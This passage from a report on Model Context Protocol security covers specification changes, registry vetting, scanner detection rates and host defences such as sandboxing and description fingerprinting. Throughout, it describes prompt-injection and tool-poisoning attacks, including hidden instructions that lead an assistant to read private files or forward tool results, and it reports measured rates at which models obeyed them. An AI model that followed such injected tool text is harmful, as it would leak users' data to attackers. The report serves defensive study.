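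Hosts also must not reuse their credentials with a different login service. The designers formally deprecated automatic registration, which had flaws in almost all the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested. Its replacement identifies a host by a document at a web address. This proves who controls the address, but a malicious program on the user's own machine can still present a trusted host's address. Login services therefore need to show extra warnings in such cases.

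Some commentators gave the July revision too much credit. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri's *The New MCP Specification* attributes strict OAuth 2.1 rules to the revision, although the OAuth 2.1 framework was already more than a year old. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* corrects a similar mistake about audience-bound tokens.

### What the July revision moved to developers

The July revision also removed several features from the core protocol, mainly to help it scale. Earlier versions kept a session open between a host and a particular server, but large operators wanted any copy of a server to be able to answer any request. The table shows who is now responsible for the related security work.

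| Feature | What replaces it | Who has to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions, with an identifier in a standard header | Handles that the server creates and the host returns | Tool developer |
| Requests that a server could send to a host at any time | Questions that a server can ask only in reply to a call | Tool developer, who must check the returned data |
| Roots, through which a host told a server which folders to use | Tool inputs or server settings | Tool developer; deployer |
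| Sampling, through which a server could use the host's model | A direct connection to a model company | Tool developer |
| Logging messages within the protocol | General logging tools | Tool developer; operator |
| Long-running tasks, previously an experimental part of the core | An optional extension | Tool developer; operator |

Roots, Sampling and Logging are deprecated but will keep working for at least twelve months.

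Handles are the most important change for tool developers. Suppose an assistant starts an order with a shop's tool server, which returns the handle "cart 1043". The assistant includes this handle in later calls to identify the cart. If the server doesn't check who is calling, an attacker can try "cart 1042" and see another customer's order.

The official guidance forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity. It also recommends that servers use random handles and tie each one to the user named in the token. But a server without a login has no user to tie the handle to, so anyone who obtains the handle can use it. Leaving authorisation optional is therefore riskier than it was before July, at least for open servers that store private data.

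Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that prompt injection can steal a handle because the model sees it in the conversation. The theft is serious only if the server breaks the rule about proof of identity. But even if the server checks the caller, an injected instruction can make the user's own assistant misuse the user's handle, because the request would still come from a legitimate caller.

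Zavodchik and colleagues at the security company Akamai describe further duties. Each request now carries unsigned information about the host, so a server that accepts a claim such as "this caller is an administrator" can grant access to the wrong caller. Developers can also copy tool inputs into message headers to help with routing, which might expose passwords to every system that handles the message. Long-running tasks need limits because an attacker can start a resource-intensive one and disconnect.

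Akamai concludes that security decisions the protocol used to enforce increasingly fall to server developers and platform operators. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports the same view, but relies on Akamai's analysis. The conclusion is somewhat overstated. According to the NSA, the older protocol didn't tie sessions to identities either, so careful developers already had to do that themselves. However, developers now design their own handles instead of using one standard header, which gives them more ways to make a mistake.

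The revision also removed some risks. Protocol sessions no longer exist, so attackers can't steal them, and under the new rules a compromised server can't interrupt a user with unexpected requests. The new headers let a gateway see which tool a call is for without reading the whole message. Servers can no longer give different tool lists to different connections, which makes it easier to notice when a list changes.

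### Signed and version-locked descriptions

None of the July changes requires a host to notice a rug pull. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity and verification controls as a separate category of threat. Signed, version-locked descriptions would fill part of this gap. For the weather tool, they could work like this:

1. The developer signs the tool's name, description, inputs and version number together.
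2. The host checks the signature, shows the description to the user and stores its fingerprint after approval.
3. The host compares the fingerprint each time it fetches the tool list.
4. If anything has changed, the host disables the tool until someone approves the new version.

Step 3 would have caught the added instruction to read a private file. This step works without a signature, and even when the developer is dishonest, because the host does the comparison. A signature adds evidence of who wrote the description, which helps after an account takeover, as signed releases do.

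This protection covers only the description. The server that copied Postmark users' emails could do so in its code without changing its description. A remote server can change its behaviour in the same way, and a legitimate server can still return malicious text from a website.

The most obvious drawback is more approval requests. If a user has ten servers and each changes a description once a month, that adds 120 requests a year, and people already read such requests poorly. Showing only the changed words and letting a deployer review each change once for all its staff would both help. Signatures also require someone to confirm which key belongs to which developer and to revoke stolen keys. Volunteers are unlikely to manage this well unless a registry or the SDK handles most of these tasks.

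The NSA goes further and recommends signing each message and giving it an expiry time, so that nobody can record it and send it again later. Encrypted connections already protect messages between two machines, but signatures would also protect messages that pass through intermediaries and provide better evidence after an incident. However, both sides would have to manage keys for every exchange, which seems reasonable for a bank transfer but excessive for a weather forecast.

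The Secure Model Context Protocol (SMCP), a proposed variant of MCP, would build several such protections into the protocol. It adds a common identity system, mutual identity checks, rules about what each party may do, and audit logs. This would address much of the NSA's criticism. However, someone would have to issue and revoke the identities, and hosts and servers would both have to support SMCP before anyone could rely on its protections. SMCP also can't prevent an identified server from acting maliciously, or stop a model from following instructions in a tool's output.

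A simpler set of guarantees would get much of the benefit at a lower cost:

- Where one program can check another, the specification should require the check and the official SDKs should perform it by default. The audience check doesn't meet this standard, because the TypeScript SDK leaves it off by default.
- An SDK should make developers choose explicitly before it runs a command that may come from someone else.
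- The protocol should define a standard version number and fingerprint for tool descriptions, so that hosts, registries and deployers can all compare the same thing.
- The project should test its security rules. It already scores SDKs on how well they conform to the specification, and Model Context Protocol reports that the official Ruby SDK passed every test. Similar tests could send a server a token meant for another server and see whether it refuses.

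### Who decides

MCP now belongs to a legal entity under LF Projects, part of the Linux Foundation, but a small group makes the technical decisions. According to Model Context Protocol's governance rules, six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and the Lead Maintainers can veto any decision. The Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who also works there and took on the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

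The rules give membership to individuals and reserve no seats for companies. This is meant to prevent any single organisation from taking control, but the rules don't limit how many leaders one company may employ. If someone proposed OX's changes again, the final decision would rest with two people who have worked for the company that called the behaviour "expected". Under the rules, Lead Maintainers should explain their reasoning publicly. Changing the governance rules requires a proposal from a Lead Maintainer, approval by two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the consent of LF Projects.

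In July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a process that lets anyone propose a change to the specification by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal. A maintainer must sponsor the proposal. The leaders of the relevant working group can close it if it doesn't fit their plans, but they must give a reason, and its author can appeal to the Core Maintainers. A proposal also needs a working implementation before it becomes final, which is a sensible rule for security features because they are often more complex than they look on paper.

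Removing an unsafe feature is slow because the project promises at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. Operators need that time to update their servers, but the delay also keeps automatic registration available until at least July 2027.

Security ideas usually go first to the Security Interest Group, which anyone can join. It examines threats and proposals and sends them to the group that can act on them. Its scope, as Model Context Protocol describes it, covers much of what the NSA and OX complained about, including signed statements of a server's identity, the isolation of STDIO programs and tamper-evident records. The group is also considering whether a change to an approved tool should count as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again or a security event. Until the project decides, each host maker has to set its own policy.

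## What registries check before listing a tool

A registry can inspect a tool before anyone installs it, and one inspection serves every later user. The inspection's usefulness depends on whether the registry holds the tool's code or only links to it.

### Links and stored copies

When Song and colleagues submitted a test server to three popular registries, they were mainly asked for its name and its address on GitHub, a website where developers publish code. Unlike the package repository npm, these registries didn't store the code. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, call registries that store the code centralized and those that don't decentralized.

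Suppose a link-only registry inspects a weather server on Monday and marks it safe, and the developer replaces the code on Tuesday. Anyone who follows the link on Wednesday gets code that the registry has not inspected but still labels safe.

An attacker can also take over the link. If a developer renames or deletes a GitHub account, an attacker can register the abandoned name and create a project with the same title, and the registry's old link then leads to the attacker's code. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries and found 304 that could be taken over this way. That is less than 0.5%, but a user who checked the original developer's reputation would find nothing wrong.

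A registry can prevent both problems for servers that run on the user's machine by approving one exact version. Docker, a company that makes software for packaging programs, now ties each server it builds for its catalogue to a specific commit, a fixed state of the code, and uses AI agents to review incoming changes. No registry can approve an exact version of a remote server, because it never receives the code. It can only store the approved tool descriptions and compare them with the current ones.

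### Two upload tests

Song and colleagues' test server offered one tool, "get_current_weather". The top of the code contained a harmless function named "get_weather_forecast", but the tool called "get_weather_forcast", a function with a misspelled name that the researchers had hidden below many blank lines. The documentation stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how. Smithery, MCP.so and Glama all accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

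The misspelled function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that looked only for harmful code would have correctly passed it. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether these registries would catch real malware. It does show that none of them acted on a plain statement of malicious intent, which a human reviewer would have noticed within a minute. The test dates from about June 2025, and the registries may have become stricter since.

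OX Security tried the same thing more widely in 2026. According to OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, nine of eleven registries accepted its malicious test entry "with no review" and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves one registry unaccounted for. The count of nine is more reliable than OX's estimates of downloads and exposed servers, because it is easy to verify whether a website published an entry.

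Both tests measured how easily a malicious tool gets listed, not how many people would install it. MCP.so alone had over 13,000 servers in June 2025, and a new entry with no reputation might attract few users.

### What scanners catch

Registries could scan every submission automatically. Zhao and colleagues tested two scanners on the 120 malicious servers mentioned earlier, ten for each of twelve types of attack. One, mcp-scan, looks for known patterns and traces how data could flow between tools, while the other, AI-Infra-Guard, has a language model read the code and settings.

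The four servers that mcp-scan caught all had poisoned tool descriptions. It largely ignores the rest of a server. AI-Infra-Guard did much better with malicious code than with misleading text:

| Where the attack was | AI-Infra-Guard's detections |
|---|---|
| Start commands and program code (five types) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Names, descriptions and outputs (six types) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions, and none of the ten with deceptive information about the server itself. It was also weak on the twelfth type, in which a server gives the user a doctored prompt. This gap is serious because tool poisoning and tool shadowing both work through text.

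These rates are only a rough guide. The researchers assembled the servers from a small stock of parts, including ten malicious tools and seven pieces of malicious start-up code, so many servers used the same trick. AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-4o and would probably do better with a newer model. The sample also contained no harmless servers, so the test didn't measure how often either scanner raises a false alarm.

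Zhao and colleagues consider AI-Infra-Guard costly and slow, at about $0.50 and ten minutes per scan. But a registry could scan 13,000 servers for only about $6,500, and many scans can run at once. Checking the alarms would take more effort. If one server in ten triggered an alarm and each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would need 650 hours, and every update could raise new alarms. The scanner mcp-scan has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A registry should therefore use an isolated machine.

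### Review rules in late 2026

The official MCP Registry, Anthropic's directory and OpenAI's directory publish their rules. Anthropic has separate procedures for connectors, which are remote tool servers, and plugins, which are packages of files that may include a local server.

| Directory | Who it verifies | What it scans | What happens to updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | The owner of a GitHub account or web domain | No code; it leaves this to others | No security scan by the registry |
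| Anthropic, connectors | A paid account holder, who supplies company and contact details | Compliance with policy, automatically; reviewers test some connectors | New tools go live at once |
| Anthropic, plugins | A paid account holder | Validity and security | It scans each new version, and the old one stays until the new one passes |
| OpenAI | The legal identity of a person or business | Tools and their behaviour, by automated scan or manual review | It rechecks tool definitions periodically, but holds no copy of the server's code |

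The official registry mainly protects against impersonation. A name such as "io.github.username/server" shows which GitHub account published the entry, and Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026) lists another check that the publisher owns the linked package. So a stranger can't publish under PayPal's domain. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so a verified name isn't evidence that the publisher is honest. OpenAI's identity check is stronger because it gives investigators a real person or business to look for.

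Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* says that the official registry leaves security scanning to package repositories and to other registries that reuse its data. A remote server has no package, so only those other registries can scan it, and nobody does if they assume that entries in the official registry are already safe. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says that users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and that the registry won't remove servers merely because they have security vulnerabilities. Although the policy says this openly, many users will probably assume that an official registry has checked the servers it lists. The registry is still a preview, and one of the people behind it told Socket, a security company, that source-code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would come after the first version.

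Some independent registries do more. For example, Stacklok, which runs the ToolHive registry, scores servers through manual reviews and automated checks, which it repeats regularly. Its criteria include GitHub stars and the number of maintainers, which are better measures of popularity than of safety.

Anthropic and OpenAI have rules against the main text-based attacks. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or interfere with Claude's use of other tools. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban text that seeks secrets or manipulates how the model uses other plugins. Neither set of rules gives a detection rate for the scans that enforce it. Both companies also exclude tools that transfer money or cryptocurrency, which limits the worst losses even when an attack goes undetected.

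Anthropic lists most connectors as "Community" after an automatic scan. It may select especially useful ones for a "Verified" checkmark and a closer review, in which staff run each tool. Anthropic states that this "isn't a security audit", although another page of its documentation describes verified connectors as reviewed for "security, reliability, and compatibility". A functional test would not have exposed the malicious weather tool, because it always returned a correct forecast.

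The companies differ most on updates. Suppose the weather tool ran on a remote server and its developer changed the description to include the instruction to read a private file. In Anthropic's directory, Claude would receive the new description the next time it connected, unless another safeguard blocked it. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* says there is "no scheduled re-review", although Anthropic's directory policy mentions ongoing reviews. OpenAI would keep using the old description until the new one passed its automated checks. OpenAI thus makes the comparison of descriptions that the previous section recommended, once for all users of its directory.

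However, OpenAI compares only tool definitions, so an email server could start copying messages, as in the Postmark case, and still pass the check. OpenAI acknowledges that changes to a server take effect before a scan can find them.

None of these rules sets a deadline for removing a malicious tool. When the official registry removes a server, it marks the entry "deleted", and other registries decide whether to do the same. Under Model Context Protocol, they should collect new data about once an hour, so a removal could reach them fairly quickly, but it doesn't uninstall the server. OpenAI has more control because it also makes the host application. It can remove a plugin without notice, which makes the plugin unavailable in ChatGPT.

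### What browser-extension stores have learned

Browser extensions are a good comparison for AI tools because they are small programs, mostly from outside developers, that often have access to private data. Google has reviewed them in its Chrome Web Store for years, and its researchers reported the results in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015). Their system had a measured detection rate of 96.5%. Over three years, they identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of creation.

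Vetting prevented a lot of harm, but the fewer than 100 malicious extensions that escaped immediate detection infected more than 50 million users. A store can catch about 99% of malicious products early and still expose a huge number of people, because a single popular product may have millions of users. Registries should report how many malicious tools they caught and how many people installed the ones they missed.

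Hsu, Tran and Fass later found, in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), that extensions containing malware stayed in the store for 380 days on average. This suggests that malware can stay in the store for a long time if it gets past the early checks. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Google's figures, since extensions that Google removed within minutes would probably not appear in the later data.

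Tool registries will probably be worse at screening tools than Google was at screening Chrome extensions. The Chrome Web Store receives the code of every version of an extension, but a directory of remote tool servers has only descriptions and test results. Registries also have to consider whether a sentence might manipulate a language model, which the store's reviewers didn't.

### Should registries be gatekeepers?

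In Song and colleagues' study, 16 of the 20 participants thought that platform providers should act as security gatekeepers. The sample is small, and the participants' opinions don't show that gatekeeping works. The better argument for it is that checking a tool once for everybody takes little effort.

The main risk is that badges give users false assurance. Most of the participants trusted badges, and Glama gave one to a server that described itself as malicious. Badges could cancel out the benefit of scanning if they lead users to install more tools. If a registry removes 57% of malicious tools, which is AI-Infra-Guard's overall rate for the eleven types in the table, the risk from each installed tool falls to 43% of its previous level. Total risk would return to its original level if users installed about 2.3 times as many tools. For attacks through text, where the scanner caught only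 30%, that would happen at about 1.4 times as many.

Reviews also cause delays. OpenAI used to lock a published tool's name and description until the developer resubmitted it, according to guidelines that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. That was a strong defence against rug pulls, but it also delayed honest improvements. In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer hesitated to make small changes because approval might take "another 90 days", though a later reply reported that publication should now be much faster. Automated rechecks remove most of the waiting, but users then depend on scanners that may judge text poorly.

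Small developers may find the requirements harder to meet. Anthropic charges no listing fee and offers no fast track, but developers need a paid Claude plan, public documentation, a privacy policy and a support contact. OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to another company's service. This makes impersonation harder, but it could also exclude a volunteer who built a useful connection to a weather website. Developers who fail a review can still give users an address to add by hand, without any review, and more people may do this if a directory is too strict.

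Finally, deciding which tools to list gives a registry commercial power. Zullo reports in *Manufact is now a Claude connector* that the company's sign-ups rose more than tenfold in the days after Anthropic listed its tool. This is one company's account of its own success, but it suggests how much business a developer could lose if a registry rejects its tool. OpenAI can remove any plugin for any reason, and it wants plugins to offer functions that its own products lack, so a developer could lose a listing because OpenAI added a similar feature. OpenAI itself decides any appeal the developer makes.

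These costs are a reason to limit what registries promise, but registries should still make basic checks. Even a small one can reasonably be expected to do the following:

- Verify that the publisher controls the account or domain behind the tool's name.
- Link each approval to an exact version, or to a stored copy of the descriptions if the server is remote.
- Replace labels such as "safe" with a dated statement, for example "automatic scan passed on 3 November, code not inspected".
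- Give users a way to report a malicious tool, and publish how long removals take.

Anthropic and OpenAI should do more, because their directories make their own products more valuable and they can block a bad tool inside those products. They should recheck a tool's description whenever it changes, have people review the most widely used tools, and give specific reasons for each removal. An independent appeal would be fairer where a developer's business depends on the listing. The appeal shouldn't delay an emergency removal, because a tool removed by mistake can be relisted the next day, but files stolen during the delay can't be recovered.

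## What host applications and models can prevent

If a malicious tool gets past a registry, the model may still ignore the instructions hidden in the tool's text, or the host application may block the resulting action if the model follows them. Users and tool developers can't supply these defences because they don't train the model or write the host's code.

### Training models to treat tool text as data

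Zhao and colleagues want model makers to train models to distinguish a user's instructions from a server's output. For example, training could include a web page that tells the model to send an email, and reward the model for summarising the page as the user asked.

Tool descriptions are harder to handle than web pages because they contain instructions that the model should follow. "Write the date as year, month, day" is a normal instruction. "Include the user's settings file so that the forecast uses the right units" looks similar, but following it would let an attacker steal the file. The model has to judge which instructions are reasonable, and it will sometimes be wrong.

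In 2025, Song and colleagues measured how often five models of that time carried out such attacks. They tried each of three attack types 30 times on each model. One poisoned description contained an instruction to report a cryptocurrency's price as 10% lower than it was, supposedly to protect users from bad decisions.

| Model | Tool poisoning | Tool shadowing | Malicious external resources | Average |
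|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 70% | 93% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 77% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0% | 83% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| All five | 64% | 52% | 81% | 66% |

The three models with the highest attack success rates were especially good at using tools, according to a public ranking the researchers cite. An attack that needs several tool calls only works if the model can make them. Llama's low rate seems to come mainly from poor tool use. In 77% of the tool-poisoning attempts, it neither carried out the attack nor refused. But GPT-4o refused all 30 shadowing attempts, so a model can also resist an attack by recognising it.

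Newer models have since replaced all five, so these rates don't show how well current models resist prompt injection. The attack still works on more recent products. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, describes a July demonstration in which researchers hid an attack in a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory. Claude Code ran the attack while trying to fix an error, even though the code project it was working on contained nothing malicious. One successful demonstration doesn't show how often the attack works.

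### Why a low rate per attempt can be too high

A model's failures add up over many attempts, just as a user's do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
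|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of a successful attack below 5% over 100 attempts, a model would need about a 99.95% chance of resisting each one. Repeated attempts take the attacker little effort, because the model reads a poisoned tool description again in every new conversation. Even at a 0.1% success rate, one attempt on each of 100,000 users would produce about 100 victims.

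Simple repetition is less effective than the table suggests, because a model that ignores a sentence once will often ignore it again. But an attacker can buy access to the same model, try hundreds of wordings in private and publish only the best one. The attacker can also choose the type of attack, so an average success rate can understate the risk. In Song and colleagues' test, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 43% of the time on average, but those that used malicious external resources succeeded 83% of the time.

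A published attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could learn from failures, and which host application the tester used.

### The same model in different hosts

Zhao and colleagues compared ten types of attack by malicious servers across host applications, using five models. They tested six types in three hosts: the chat application Claude Desktop, the coding editor Cursor, and a simple host built with the open-source framework fast-agent. The other four types ran only in Claude Desktop and fast-agent. They ran each attack 15 times per combination of host and model. The same model could be safe in one host and defenceless in another:

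| Attack | Model | Success in one host | Success in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | GPT-4o | fast-agent: 100% | Cursor: 0% |
| Misleading server name or description | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cursor: 100% | fast-agent: 67% |
| Instructions hidden in a file or other data | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Desktop: 100% | fast-agent: 13% |
| Doctored prompt template | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Desktop: 93% | fast-agent: 0% |

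With only 15 runs, a result of 0% is consistent with a true rate as high as about 22%, but the larger differences are too large to be due to chance.

One cause is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host gives the model. When the researchers put Cursor's system prompt into fast-agent, the success rate of the poisoned description against GPT-4o fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one run in 15. This defence is very easy to add, but it doesn't work for every model. In Cursor itself, the same attack succeeded every time against Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and 14 times out of 15 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Microsoft warns in its guidance for the coding editor VS Code that instructions guide the model but "aren't an enforcement boundary".

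The way a host passes a server's data to the model also affects security. Claude Desktop supplied the data as text files, while fast-agent inserted it directly into the user's message. The attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 worked far better in Claude Desktop, even though separate files might seem safer. Host makers can't reliably predict such effects, and a model's maker can't test every host, so each host maker should test its own product with each model it offers.

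Six of the ten attack types succeeded every time in every combination tested. In four of them, the malicious part was in the server's code, which the model never receives. In the fifth, the server's start command requested access to the whole disk, and every host allowed it. In the sixth, the model passed a tool's malicious output on to the user. Better model training would not prevent the first five, so the host has to limit what a server can do.

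### Showing and locking descriptions

A host can start by showing the full text the model will read. Few private users will study it, but a deployer's security staff or an outside researcher might, and they can't report an instruction the host hides. Zhao and colleagues also want hosts to show the inputs and outputs of each tool call.

The host can then lock what the user approved by comparing fingerprints, as described earlier. The lock should cover a tool's inputs as well as its description. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health information, supposedly because of allergies. A developer could add that input later without changing the main description.

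The registry duty recommended earlier, to approve an exact version, protects users only if the host verifies that it received that version. In September 2026, the security company AIR published a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, four widely used coding agents. These agents let a plugin be tied to one exact version of its code, but AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how an attacker could bypass this restriction and have the agent automatically install a malicious replacement. According to Constantin (2026), the owner of the plugin's code repository could make the swap without a click from the user. No plugin marketplace could fix the flaw, so users had to update the agent itself.

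Asking the user about every change to a locked description would add to the approval fatigue described earlier. The host could accept a corrected spelling after an automatic check, but disable a tool if it has gained a new input or its description now mentions files or other tools. A simple program can reliably detect a new input. Judging whether a reworded sentence is harmless is harder, so the host should require approval for doubtful changes.

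### Sandboxing and AgentBound

Many hosts start local servers with all the user's privileges. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported a weakness called TrustFall in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. *The TrustFall Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a developer who opened a malicious project and pressed Enter at the "trust this folder" prompt also started whatever tool servers the project listed, with no sandbox. On automated build systems, the attack worked without the keypress.

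Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, propose a sandbox modelled on the permissions of Android phones. It works in four steps:

1. The developer supplies a manifest that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. Anything not on the list is forbidden.
2. When the server first runs, the user turns each item into a specific permission, such as one folder or one web address.
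3. AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container that can reach only those folders and addresses. The server's code doesn't need to change.
4. If the AI application asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops the server.

Most existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers had a language model read each server's code and write one. This cost less than $100 for 296 of the most popular servers. They then sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers, but 74% of the developers never replied. The paper reports 80.9% accuracy, which appears to be based on 17 manifests that developers accepted and four that they rejected.

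The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The automatic versions agreed with them on 787 of 816 permissions (96.4%). Many of those decisions were easy, since few servers need a camera or Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely. Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions, which would stop some of a server's features from working, and six were unnecessary permissions. Missing permissions are safer, but users who often run into them might turn the sandbox off.

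Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight, stopped some in a ninth, and failed against the other five. For example, it blocked a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, because that address wasn't on the list of allowed addresses. It didn't block a clock server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through a different tool that was allowed to make them.

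The tests also relied on people making good decisions. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests by hand, and a tester approved the permissions. An ordinary user might approve too much, particularly because most servers plausibly need broad access. Of the 296 servers, 83% needed outgoing internet access and 74% needed to read files, the two permissions required to steal data. The protection therefore depends on limiting these permissions to a narrow folder and a short list of addresses. A host could make this easier by offering the current project folder as the default.

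AgentBound slows servers only slightly. In the paper's measurements, it added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time, then 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.3 on a Linux machine. People are unlikely to notice either delay, because the model itself takes much longer to respond.

However, a container doesn't protect the user if its settings are too permissive. The start command that got past every host in Zhao and colleagues' test ran the server inside Docker but gave the container access to the user's entire disk. Hosts should refuse such commands or at least require a separate, explicit approval.

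### Keeping servers apart

AgentBound would not have stopped the weather tool. The weather server needs to contact its developer's computer to get a forecast, so its list of allowed addresses would include that computer, and a different tool read the private file.

The host has to control what passes between tools. Zhao and colleagues suggest blocking calls that don't suit the task, such as a call to a web tool in response to a request to inspect a file. One of their test servers had a tool with instructions in its description to call it after every other tool and give it their results for a "security check". A host with a rule against sending one server's results to another would block this even if the description misled the model.

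Such a rule would also block a lot of useful work, such as finding a date in an email and looking up the weather for that day. A more practical rule would let short, ordinary values such as a date or a city pass between servers, and require approval for file contents or long passages of text. An attacker could still send a password disguised as a city name, so the host should apply stricter rules to data from folders and accounts that the user has marked as private.

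The host can also load only the tools that a task needs, so users don't have to disconnect the others by hand. If the user asks about the weather, the model doesn't need the descriptions of the email and payment tools. This has no downside for the user when the host picks the right tools. If the host leaves out a tool that the task needs, the assistant has to request it, and the host then has to decide whether what the user asked for justifies loading it.

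### Approving low-risk actions automatically

These limits make it safer for a host to approve routine actions without asking, but deciding which actions are routine is difficult. Domus Docs' *OpenCode* lists the default permissions of OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent. The agent asks the user before touching files outside the project folder, and it blocks reading of files that typically hold passwords and keys. But it runs shell commands without asking, and these can usually read the same files. A rule for one tool offers little protection if another tool can do the same thing without approval.

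Fixed rules are predictable but crude. A host can instead have a second model judge each action, as Claude Code's automatic check does. Even an imperfect check can improve on manual approval, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. But a language model that reads the attacker's text can also be misled by it. The host can reduce this risk by showing the checking model only the user's request and the proposed action, without the tool descriptions and outputs that may have misled the first model.

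Actions that look harmless one at a time are harder to judge. Reading a file and asking for a forecast are both low-risk, but the weather attack needed only those two actions. Automatic checks should therefore take into account where the data in a request came from. A person should still decide whether to allow some actions, such as payments, irreversible deletions, and messages to new recipients, however safe they look.

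### When host makers exclude malicious servers

Some host makers deny all responsibility for malicious tool servers by excluding them from the threat model, a statement of which attacks a product should resist. In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security published a flaw in OpenCode that led to a dispute over such an exclusion.

When a developer signs in to a remote tool server, the server supplies the web address of the login page. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026), OpenCode on Windows put this address into a PowerShell command that opened the browser, without making sure that Windows would treat it only as an address. A malicious server could therefore include a command in the address, and the developer's computer would run it. Checking that the address began with "https" didn't help, because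 the attack used an ordinary HTTPS address.

Pillar reported the flaw privately on 29 August, and OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, fixed it on 28 September. But Anomaly published no security advisory and didn't request a CVE entry. It described the change as a reorganisation of the code that opens the browser. Pillar warned that scanners and automatic alerts would therefore miss computers with the old version (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*).

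Anomaly's reason was that a malicious server is outside its threat model. OpenCode's security policy excludes the behaviour of external servers that users configure. It also states that the permission system isn't a sandbox and advises people who need isolation to run OpenCode in a container or virtual machine.

The argument for this policy is reasonable. The user chose the server, and no host maker can vouch for thousands of outside developers. A local server can already run any code once the host starts it, as stated in the MCP project's security policy, so a flaw that lets it run code gives it no new ability. If host makers published an alert for everything a malicious local server could do, deployers would soon ignore the alerts.

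This argument doesn't fit the OpenCode case, because the flaw concerned *remote* servers. A developer who adds a remote server agrees to send it some data, but not to let it run programs on their computer. An attacker could also have taken over a legitimate server after the developer added it. The mistake was in OpenCode's own handling of the address, which no user or tool developer could have fixed. OpenCode opened the browser with a widely used package whose risk on Windows had been public since 2023, and kept using an old version after the package's maintainers fixed the problem.

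Other projects treated very similar flaws as vulnerabilities. The Hacker News notes that a nearly identical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects hosts to remote servers, received a CVE entry in 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-58062 Detail* records another, in an extension for VS Code. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes this way of opening a browser as a common pitfall for host makers. Anomaly had published advisories for other OpenCode flaws earlier in 2026, so it already had a procedure and could have published one for this flaw with very little effort. Without an advisory, many deployers had no way of knowing that they needed to update.

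Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a developer who opens Claude Code to review a stranger's proposed changes to a project. Claude Code runs the attacker's commands as soon as it opens. Opening a change to review it isn't consent to run it. A host could hold back any commands that come with a project's files until the user approves them, and ask again only if the commands change.

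A host maker's security policy can fairly exclude harm that a server causes with access the user knowingly gave it, such as a false forecast from a weather server. It shouldn't exclude flaws in the host's own code or access the user never agreed to. A policy that tells users to provide their own container leaves each of them with a job the host maker could do once for everyone. AgentBound's results suggest that a built-in sandbox would slow the product very little, although someone would still have to maintain the manifests and help users whose tools stop working.

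## What platforms can control through API management

A sandbox in the host limits what a tool can do on one person's computer. Model platforms and deployers can also control tools centrally through API management, which means deciding who may call which tool, with which credential, how often and under which rules. How much a platform can control depends on where the tool and the model run. This table compares three set-ups, including one with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its entries are derived from the path the data takes in each set-up.

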